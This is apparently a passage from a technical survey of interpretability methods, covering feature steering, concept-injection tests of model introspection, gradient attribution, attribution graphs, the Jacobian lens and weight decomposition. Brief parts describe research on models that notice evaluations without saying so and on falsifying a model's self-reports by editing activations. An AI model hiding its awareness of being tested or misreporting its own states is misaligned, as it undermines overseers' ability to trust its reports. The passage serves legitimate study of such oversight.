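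A weak push usually has no visible effect and a very strong one ruins the text, but there may be a useful range in between. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, cite a study in which 190 people rated text steered towards six emotions at eight strengths. Stronger steering generally made the target emotion more noticeable, but beyond a threshold the text became less and less coherent. In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet and found a middle range of strengths that shifted its answers on social questions with little loss of accuracy on knowledge tests. Accuracy fell outside that range. Within it, steering a feature connected with gender bias also changed the model's measured bias about age, so a push can have unintended effects even when the text stays readable.

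### Injecting a concept and asking about it

All these experiments look for the effect of a forced activation in what the model writes or draws. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model can also report that someone has tampered with its activations. The work first appeared in October 2025 and set off a dispute that is still going on. The main experiment, concept injection, has four steps:

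1. Record the activations just before the model's answer to "Tell me about" followed by a word, for each of 50 words, and subtract the average for other words. The result is a direction for that word.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and that some trials are controls. Then ask: "Do you detect an injected thought?"
3. Add the direction at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply, or add nothing.
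4. Have another language model grade the reply. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, claims an injection, names the right concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the concept.

The last condition matters because a steered model tends to mention the injected concept anyway. Once the concept appears in its reply, the model could infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never claimed one. The model usually denied that anything had happened when the injection was weak, and the concept dominated its reply when the injection was strong. With "vegetables" injected, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

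Lindsey checked several simpler explanations:

- The injection might make the model say yes to anything. But the same directions didn't increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions whose answer is no.
- The model might claim an injection as an excuse to mention the concept. When the prompt allowed it to talk about any concept it liked after saying no, it still succeeded in 18 percent of 50 trials.
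- Any disturbance might do. Random directions had to be as long as a concept direction at strength 8, four times the usual strength, to have any effect, and then led to claims of detection in only 9 of 100 trials.

Much of this effect depended on the explanation in the prompt, however. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the injected concept.

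In a second experiment, the researchers set the model's reply to "bread" where that made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally called the word an accident. If they had also injected the direction for "bread" into its activations before the reply, it tended to accept the word as its own and explain why it had chosen it. The model's account of its intentions evidently depends in part on its earlier activations, so a researcher can make that account false by changing them.

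### Replications in open models

Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude, so they turned to models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest, while Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, worked mainly with the smaller Gemma 3 27B. Both groups found the same basic pattern:

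| Model | Claims an injection | Claims one and names the concept | Claims one when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | counted only with the right name | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layers | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, moderate strength | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Lederman and Mahowald, for example, left incoherent replies out of their percentages.

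From the gap between the two middle columns, the researchers argue that the models detect that something is wrong but not what it is. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple". Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and right ones came later, after about 43 words for one layer. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen claimed an injection about as often as before but, for injections in the later layers, mentioned the right concept much less often. These results fit a model that first reports an anomaly and then guesses the concept, with the continued injection sometimes supplying the answer.

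Lederman and Mahowald's controls were less clean than Lindsey's. At many layers, injection made Qwen as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29 percent of coherent replies and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 percent. At the better layers, Qwen reported an injected thought of its own more often than it agreed to any of these control questions, so Lederman and Mahowald still believe there is a real effect.

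Macar and colleagues offer a different argument that the model's claims of detection don't come merely from a tendency to say yes. If a single direction in the network meant "yes", reversing an injection that pushed the network toward "yes" would push it away, so at most one of two opposite injections could produce a claim of detection. They took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two in both directions. For 23.3 percent of the pairs, both injections produced a claim of detection. They traced detection to features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features, which by default promote the answer "No".

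This circuit comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about as often when there was none (42.3 percent) as when there was one. In another model with public intermediate versions, the ability appeared when training began to use pairs of better and worse answers. Assistant training also seems to teach models to deny having inner states. Removing a direction that drives refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and its false claims from 0 to 7.3 percent. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) got a similar increase in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters just by adding to the prompt a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Sensitivity to the injection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

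### What are the models reporting?

Smaller models look much worse. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compares the question about injected thoughts with unrelated questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. In the small models it tests, injection raises the score for "yes" equally on both, which fully explains the apparent detection. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight models with up to 15 billion parameters whether their computation had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, none did better than chance, and the pooled AUC was 0.5007. Yet in the two models for which he had calibrated the strength of the change, a linear probe detected it from the same activations with 75 and 95.8 percent accuracy. A model he trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly. The activations contained the information, but models without this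 training didn't put it into their answers. Ferrara generalizes this result to current open models, which goes too far because the positive results come from models with 27 to 405 billion parameters.

The harder objection, which concerns the larger models, is that Lindsey's design can't separate "someone changed my activations" from "something is odd here", because both are true in exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two by adding trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

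Singh and colleagues add that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can introspect. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size would detect injections very well, but nobody would call that introspection. They don't conclude that models lack the ability. Lindsey also says that he did not directly demonstrate an internal representation of the model's own state. The evidence supports the narrower claim that in some large models, an injection causes reports of an injection, and that a general habit of saying yes doesn't fully explain these reports.

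Later studies use narrower tasks. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models which of ten token positions had received the injection, and found two small groups of attention heads with different roles in the answer. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested a direction for pain, chosen to be distinct from fear and general unpleasantness, and found that models generally do not report it.

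### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

If the goal is only to change what a model writes, prompting usually works better than forcing a unit on. *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compares methods of making two Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Prompting averaged about 0.9, and the best fine-tuning method, which trains the model further on examples, averaged about 0.7. Forcing on difference-of-means directions or autoencoder features scored about 0.2. Difference-of-means directions were still among the best at detecting concepts in text, which shows that a direction can detect a concept well and be poor at making a model write about it.

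Later tests suggest that part of the gap between steering and prompting came from choosing the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), point out that a feature may be active for a concept in the input without promoting that concept in the output. Choosing features by their effect on the output improved steering two to three times. The same problem occurs in vision models. Labarta and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 to 15 percent of autoencoder features in CLIP, which matches images with text, can be meaningfully steered. Wu and colleagues reported later in 2025 that training the direction specifically for steering also narrowed the gap substantially.

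Prompting can't replace steering as an experiment, though. A prompt changes almost every activation, so it can't show what one direction does. It also reveals to the model what the researcher wants, which is one reason developers steer models in some of their tests before release.

### Can cause, or normally does cause?

Forcing proves that a unit or direction *can* produce a behaviour. Add a unit to the small network, h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), and let the output be

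y = h1 − 2·h2 − 3·h3

Unit h3 is zero for all four inputs, so it never affects the output. But clamping it at 1 lowers every output by 3. Someone who knew only the clamping result would think h3 was the most powerful unit in the network.

Clamping a feature at ten times its highest recorded value raises the same doubt, since no text in the recordings put the model in that state. Researchers can reduce the doubt by forcing a part only to values it takes on ordinary inputs, and by removing it where it is naturally active. The tree units passed the second test, because the trees shrank when Bau and colleagues switched those units off. Radford and colleagues showed that the sentiment neuron follows the tone of a review and can set that tone, but they did not report what the network writes without the neuron.

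Forcing a unit on can change a model's behavior as intended even if the researcher has not found the cause of that behavior. Labarta and colleagues gave eight machine-learning specialists a tool for turning features of CLIP up or down and asked them to investigate two faults. In one, a word written across a picture changed the model's answer, and in the other, a person's gender did. All eight corrected both faults, although some had not worked out what was wrong or which feature was responsible.

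## What do gradients measure?

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one of the numbers it depends on changes very slightly. Developers compute gradients during training to decide how to adjust each weight. Researchers can use the same computation, backpropagation, on a trained network to measure how sensitive an output is to each unit. One backward pass gives the gradient of one output with respect to every unit, whereas changing the units one at a time takes a separate run for each. For the MLP units of GPT-2 small, that would be 36,864 runs per token position.

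### From the output back to the inputs

Backpropagation starts at the output and works back layer by layer. In the small network, a small rise in h1 raises y by the same amount, and a small rise in h2 lowers y by twice the amount, so the gradients for h1 and h2 are 1 and −2. At (1,1) both units are on, so ReLU lets small changes through, and x1 reaches each unit with a weight of 1. The gradient for x1 is the sum over the two routes:

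∂y/∂x1 = 1·1 + (−2)·1 = −1

At (0.5,0), h2 is off, so no gradient passes through its ReLU, leaving a gradient of 1. In a deep network, the program computes each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it, so a backward pass takes only about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

A gradient is reliable only for small changes. At (0.5,0), y is 0.5, so the gradient of 1 predicts y = 1.5 if x1 rises by 1. The true value is 0.5, because h2 becomes active when x1 passes 1 and brings y back down. Much of the work on gradient methods is an attempt to get around this limit.

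### Dividing the output among the inputs

Researchers often want to know how much each input contributed to an output. A simple way to estimate this is to multiply each input by its gradient. At (1,1) this gives −1 for each input, a total of −2, even though y is 0 at both (1,1) and (0,0). The mismatch arises because the calculation assumes the gradient is constant between those two points, when it actually changes.

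Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient along the way. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input b and moves in a straight line to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂x_i at the point b + α(x − b) dα

Here i is the number of the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x. Between (0,0) and (1,1), the gradient for x1 is 1 on the first half of the line and −1 on the second. The average is 0, so each input gets 0. The total now matches the difference in y, and it always does, a property known as completeness:

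IG_1 + IG_2 + … = y(x) − y(b)

In practice, a program approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 points on the line.

Completeness fixes the total but doesn't make the individual numbers informative. At (1,1), both inputs get 0, even though switching off either one changes y from 0 to 1. With (0,1) as the baseline, x1 gets −1 and x2 gets 0. Each result describes only the difference from one particular baseline. For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image, so a black pixel always gets 0, even if its blackness is what identified the object.

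### Saliency maps that ignore the weights

A saliency map is an image of each pixel's gradient or attribution. The maps often trace the outline of the object, which makes them look convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the originals. Random weights contain no learned information about birds, so a map that explained why the trained network classified an image as a bird should change when the weights are randomized.

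Maps of plain gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular variant, hardly changed when the researchers randomized the later layers. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a trained network.

The small network shows how this can happen. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU in the backward pass, which gives cleaner pictures. At (1,1) it discards the −2 that arrives at h2 and keeps the 1 that arrives at h1, so each input gets 1 instead of the true gradient, −1. Changing the output weight of h2 from −2 to −5 changes the true gradient to −4, but guided backpropagation still gives 1.

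Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Binder, Weber and colleagues point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023) that a map of pure noise passes easily. They also show that randomizing the later layers preserves much of the pattern of strong and weak activations, so some similarity between the maps is legitimate.

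### Building an input for a unit

Feature visualization also relies on gradients. To raise a unit's activation, it repeats the step

x ← x + η·∂h/∂x

where h is the unit's activation and η is a small step size. Starting from (0.6, 0.6), the gradients of h2 for both inputs are 1, so the inputs rise together for as long as the program runs. If the researcher caps them at 1, the result is (1,1). The same procedure gives (1,1) for h1, so it fails to tell the two units apart, as the top inputs did. Starting from (0,0) with h2 as the target, it never moves, because h2 is off and its gradient is zero.

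In image networks, the more serious doubt is whether a visualization shows what activates the unit in ordinary use. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added units to networks that can distinguish visualizations from photographs. Visualizations of the altered networks then showed pictures the researchers had chosen, while the networks processed ordinary photographs almost as before. Standard research models have probably not been tampered with in this way, but the team also found that, even in an unaltered network, visualizations activate many layers very differently from natural images of the same thing. A visualization therefore shows something that activates the unit, but researchers still have to check with real images whether the same thing normally activates it.

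### Estimating thousands of patches at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, avoids a separate run for every swap by estimating all the results from two forward passes and one backward pass. In the form that Cirillo and colleagues give, the estimate is

change in the metric ≈ (a_source − a) · gradient,

where a is the activation in the destination run and the gradient is that of the metric at a. For a list of activations, the program multiplies entry by entry and adds up the products.

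For the swaps from (1,1) into (0,1), this gives +1 for h1 and −2 for h2. Both figures are exact because y is a weighted sum of the two units. The estimate can be wrong when a step between the activation and the output is not linear. Let z be the sum that enters h2 before ReLU. It is −1 in the run on (0,0) and 1 in the run on (1,1). Swapping the value 1 into the run on (0,0) turns h2 on and changes y from 0 to −2, but attribution patching gives an estimate of 0 because the gradient at z = −1 is zero.

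*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two main ways that transformers produce such false negatives and proposes a repair for each. The first occurs when an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one token, which leaves it in the same position as h2 at (0,0). Small changes to its scores have little effect, so the gradient is almost zero even if a swap would redirect the head completely. The repair is to recompute the attention fractions exactly with the swapped query or key, which takes little compute, and to use the gradient only for the later steps.

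Cancellation is the other cause. Suppose a part raises the metric by 3 directly and lowers it by 2 through a later layer. If the gradient overestimates the second effect as −3, the total estimate is 0 instead of 1, and the part falls to the bottom of the ranking. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. With the later layer blocked, the estimate for this part is 3, so its average is no longer 0. They tested the method on models of up to 12 billion parameters and added a way to estimate the probability that it still missed an important part.

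Later fixes change how the gradient itself is computed. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) average the gradient over several points between the two inputs, as in integrated gradients. For the swap of z, the gradient is 0 on the first half of the line and −2 on the second, so the average is −1. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives −2, the right answer. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the gradient with rules for passing relevance backwards through each kind of layer. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, its estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. Such a low correlation is a good reason to check a sample of the estimates against exact swaps before relying on the rest.

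### Attribution graphs

A ranking of parts does not show what they pass to one another. In 2025 Anthropic published a method for drawing this as a graph, in two companion papers, *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen and colleagues and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey and colleagues. The graph covers a single prompt, and the researchers build it in five steps:

1. Train a replacement for the MLPs. This cross-layer transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
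2. Run the original model on the prompt. Freeze its attention patterns and the sizes by which it rescales the residual stream, and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. On this one prompt, the replacement now gives exactly the original output.
3. Compute the edges. With everything else frozen, one feature affects the input of another in a straight line, so a backward pass gives the strength of the link for changes of any size. The edge is this strength times the first feature's activation.
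4. Remove the features and edges that contribute little to the output.
5. Label the remaining features by the text that activates them, and group those with similar roles.

The small network is already simple enough to draw as a graph. At (1,1), the edge from h1 to y is 2·1 = 2 and the edge from h2 is 1·(−2) = −2. Integrated gradients gave two zeros for this input, but the graph shows two large contributions that cancel.

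Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the words "capital" and "state" activate a group of features that promotes the names of capitals in general. That group and the Texas features together activate features that promote "Austin". A direct edge also runs from Dallas to the "Austin" features, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorized shortcut.

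The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". Inserting features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". These results are strong evidence for the intermediate step, because if the model had only memorized the link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California would not have produced California's capital.

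This method leaves much unexplained. Without the corrections in step 2, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. The error terms stand for whatever the features missed, and since they have no incoming edges, a graph can't show where they come from. Freezing the attention patterns also hides why each head attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, addresses this gap by breaking attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes.

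### The Jacobian lens

A graph explains only one prompt, but averaging gradients over many prompts shows what an activation tends to do. Suppose x1 and x2 in the small network vary evenly between 0 and 1. The gradient for x1 is 1 for half of these inputs and −1 for the other half, so its average is 0. The gradients for h1 and h2 are 1 and −2 for every input, so their averages are also 1 and −2. Averaging therefore preserves effects that are the same in every context, but effects that change with context can cancel out, as they do for x1.

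Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use such an average to read Anthropic's Claude models. A Jacobian is a table of gradients with a row for each output number and a column for each input number. For every layer, they compute

J = average of ∂(final residual stream at position t′) / ∂(this layer's residual stream at position t)

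over a thousand prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, skips the remaining layers and uses the table instead:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J·h))

The norm step rescales the list of numbers, the model's final matrix multiplication, W_U, turns it into logits, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that this activation, on average, makes the model more likely to say now or later. The logit lens, an older method, is the special case in which J leaves the activation unchanged. It works well near the end of a model but less well in earlier layers, which use the residual stream differently.

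One backward pass computes the gradient of one output number, so each prompt needs as many passes as the residual stream has entries. A lens computed from ten prompts is nearly as good as one computed from a thousand.

The lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations that can be formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, each with a positive strength. We can use the lens to describe in words only the part of an activation that lies in the J-space, which never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance. The J-space is defined at every layer, but Gurnee and colleagues find readable content only from a little over a third of the way through the model. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the next word.

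### What the J-space seems to do

The lens is built from effects on output, so its contents should predict what the model says, and they do. The more interesting claim is that the model also reasons with these contents. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the activation's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions, so that strengths of 3 and 0.5, for example, would become 0.5 and 3. They left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

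On 50 such two-step questions, the swap put the predicted answer first in 70 percent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Because the direction for "spider" might already have contained some of the answer "8", the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate word before it has the answer.

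They also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it, and split that direction into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part held only 10 to 15 percent of the variance. These are the results for 90 questions:

| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer came first |
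|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the separately found direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space strengths held at their original values | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder works mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

Other tasks hardly depend on it. After a swap, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for an author, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed. Accuracy on math problems fell less when the model could write out its steps,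 presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this division to the global workspace theory of consciousness, in which a small share of the brain's information becomes available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the models experience anything. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, welcome the parallel in a collection of invited reviews, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). But they point out that the J-space is spread over ordinary units instead of having dedicated ones, and largely lacks the self-sustaining activity of the brain's workspace.

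### How far to trust the lens

In the same collection, Nanda reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. The tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model is weaker or because of mistakes in the setup. On two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate result. Nanda suggests that the facts were too easy. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the sum of the directions for "France" and "capital city", swapping the countries changes the answer without any two-step reasoning. Anthropic's timing result counts against this explanation for Claude. Nanda accepts the main claim, that models keep intermediate results in a readable form, but expects the lens to miss some of them and to show others that aren't there.

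Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions the averaging favours. An average of Jacobians need not resemble any single one of them, as with the average of 0 for x1. For a direction v of length 1, they show that

size of J·v = a · ρ_τ · ρ_c

Here a is the average size of v's effect on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). Their example of low consistency is a text that begins by announcing that today is opposite day, after which the same words call for different processing. The formula does not depend on how much of the activation's variance lies along v. The lens therefore selects directions for strong and consistent effects, and this selection may explain part of the contrast between the J-space's small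 variance and its large influence. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces the readout to predictions of a few concepts over a short stretch of coming text, and uses this analysis to improve the lens. Another variant, the R-lens, modifies the backward pass so that fewer errors build up. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the R-lens reads early layers more clearly.

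The lens can only identify concepts that fit in a single vocabulary token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list such as "spider", "legs", "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues add that some readouts make no sense to them, and they don't know why.

The lens's results also depend on the choice of words to look for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applied the lens to a model built for research on whether models notice that they are being tested without saying so. It used the lens on activations at the start of the reply to predict whether the model would produce a certain marker. The median AUC over four sets of prompts was 0.531 with Anthropic's readout, barely better than chance. It rose to 0.717 with a longer list of words, but was still close to chance on one of the four sets.

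## What can be read from the weights without running the network?

Recordings, ablations, patches and gradients all describe what a network does on the inputs that a researcher ran. The weights determine the output for every possible input, including those nobody has tried. In the small network, both units receive the sum s = x1 + x2, so the whole network reduces to

y = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1)

The first ReLU switches on at s = 0 and the second at s = 1, which gives three cases:

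| s | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from 0 to 1 | s | 0 | s |
| above 1 | s | s − 1 | 2 − s |

The last row predicts y = −1 for the input (2,1), where s = 3. The recordings of the four original inputs aren't enough to predict this. They give y = 0, 1 and 0 at s = 0, 1 and 2, which the formula s·(2 − s) also fits, but that formula gives −3 at s = 3. Running the network confirms the prediction from the weights, with h1 = 3, h2 = 2 and y = 3 − 4 = −1.

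Weights can also show which of two units with identical activations a network uses, since a unit with an output weight of 0 can't affect the network's output. Researchers have found a few trained networks, or parts of networks, that are almost this easy to read.

### Curve detectors in an image network

In 2021 Nick Cammarata and colleagues worked out from the weights how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. One of its layers has units that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. The weights into each of these units form small grids, one for each unit in the previous layer. A positive weight at the top left of a grid means that the earlier unit's activity towards the top left excites the curve detector.

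The researchers drew the grids as pictures and saw a regular pattern. Detectors of lines and simpler curves excited a curve detector where they matched the direction of its curve and inhibited it where they ran against that direction. Curve detectors with other orientations had roughly the same grids, but rotated, so one short description covered tens of thousands of weights. To test that description, the researchers used it to set new weights by hand, then replaced the trained detectors in InceptionV1 with the handmade ones. The handmade detectors responded to curves much as the originals did.

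The researchers could interpret these weights only because they already knew, from running the network, what the earlier units detected.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head uses four tables of weights, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2021 how to combine into two. Let a be the residual stream at the current position and b the residual stream at an earlier one. The query is W_Q·a and the key is W_K·b, so, leaving out biases,

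score = aᵀ·W_QK·b, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ·W_K,

where ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns. If the head then gives the earlier position a fraction p of its attention, it adds

p·W_OV·b, with W_OV = W_O·W_V,

to the current position. W_QK therefore determines where the head looks, and W_OV what it copies from there.

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, W_Q is (1, 0) and W_K is (0, 1). The score is then a1·b2, so a position with a high first entry attends to positions with a high second entry. The only nonzero number in W_QK is in its first row and second column, so a researcher can read this rule from the matrix.

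In a real model, researchers can express both tables in terms of tokens by combining them with the stored lists for the tokens and the final table that produces the logits. The result for W_OV has a row and a column for every token, and each entry is the amount by which attending to one token raises the logit of another. Large numbers on the diagonal indicate a head that copies. Wang and colleagues used the same idea to test GPT-2's name movers.

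Multiplying tables from different layers shows whether one head attends to positions based on what another head writes there. Elhage and colleagues found such a pair in a two-layer model without MLPs. The first head adds to each position information about the token before it. When the second head reaches a token that occurred earlier in the text, it attends to the position after the earlier occurrence and copies the token at that position. After "Mary Smith … Mary", it raises the logit of "Smith". The second head is an induction head, a kind that also appears in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

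The tables still don't give attention fractions, because these depend on the scores of all earlier positions in a particular text. MLPs also make the weights harder to read, because a head in a later layer reads a residual stream that includes MLP outputs.

### Addition around a circle

Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a one-layer transformer had learned an algorithm from trigonometry. They had trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after division by 113. The first clue was that the value at a given position in the stored lists for the 113 numbers rose and fell from one number to the next as a combination of a few regular waves. The weights before the logits contained waves of the same frequencies.

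These waves place each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. Adding the angles gives 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock, the remainder of 15 after division by 12. The network does the same with 113 hours. It stores cos(ωa) and sin(ωa) for a number a, where ω is a multiple of 360/113 degrees, and combines them with the values for the other number b:

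cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)·cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)·sin(ωb)

A similar formula gives the sine. The logit for a possible answer c is then roughly the sum of cos(ω(a + b − c)) over the network's frequencies. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder. With only the slowest wave, the neighbouring wrong answers would score 0.998, so a small error could change the result. Waves of other frequencies separate the right answer from its neighbours more clearly.

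Nanda and colleagues found evidence for this algorithm in the weights, and they also recorded activations and removed individual frequencies to confirm that the network uses it.

### Why large models are harder to read

In both the curve detectors and the addition network, people recognized a pattern they already had a name for. The weights of a large language model are harder to read because most of its units respond to several unrelated things, so a weight between two units has no single meaning. Researchers can instead look at directions, which are combinations of units, but superposition, the overlap of features that share units, creates misleading connections between those directions.

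In the earlier example with three features in two units, feature A has the direction (1, 0), and a later unit reads feature B with the weights (−0.5, 0.87). Their dot product is −0.5, so A seems to inhibit the unit for B. But when A occurs alone, the unit's ReLU would output zero even without this connection. The connection matters only when A and B occur together, which is rare. In a large model, almost every pair of features has some connection of this kind. Researchers can read its strength from the weights, but not how often it affects anything.

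Other connections may never affect the output. In the small network, the extra unit that stayed off for every input of zeros and ones had the largest output weight. Someone reading the weights without knowing which inputs the network receives would overestimate that unit's importance, which clamping also exaggerated.

The number of cases also grows too fast to list in a table. Two ReLUs gave only three cases, but each additional unit can double the number, and even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of MLP units. GPT-2's activation function is also smoother than a ReLU, so it doesn't divide the inputs into exact cases.

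### Dividing the weights into subcomponents

Parameter decomposition tries to split a network's weights into parts that each do one job. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a complete language model for the first time, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

It divides each table of weights into subcomponents. A subcomponent reads the activations along one direction and writes the result along another. In the small network, the weights from the inputs to the middle layer are:

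| | from x1 | from x2 |
|---|---|---|
| to h1 | 1 | 1 |
| to h2 | 1 | 1 |

One subcomponent is enough to describe this table. It reads x1 + x2 and writes the sum to both units. But the table is also the sum of one subcomponent for each input, or of one for each unit, and the weights themselves give no reason to prefer any of these. VPD makes the choice by training the subcomponents to meet four requirements:

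- **Faithful to the weights:** they add up to the original weights.
- **Minimal:** as few as possible are necessary for any particular input.
- **Faithful to the mechanism:** on any input, removing any combination of the unnecessary subcomponents, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- **Simple:** each one contains as little machinery as possible.

The small network shows why the third requirement covers every combination. Suppose it has one subcomponent for each input and runs on (1,1), where the correct output is 0. Removing both subcomponents leaves y at 0, so both would seem unnecessary in a test that only removed them together. Removing just one changes y to 1, so both are necessary.

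Without this requirement, a decomposition could also be a lookup table, with a separate subcomponent for each training example that does nothing except reproduce the right output. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that anyone could build such a table without examining the network. Requiring the unused subcomponents to be harmless in any combination rules out the table, because switching on the entries for other examples would ruin the output.

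A real model has too many possible combinations of removals to test them all, so VPD tries random ones and also runs an adversarial search, which uses gradients to look for the removals that do the most damage. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents are necessary for each token.

### What the decomposition found

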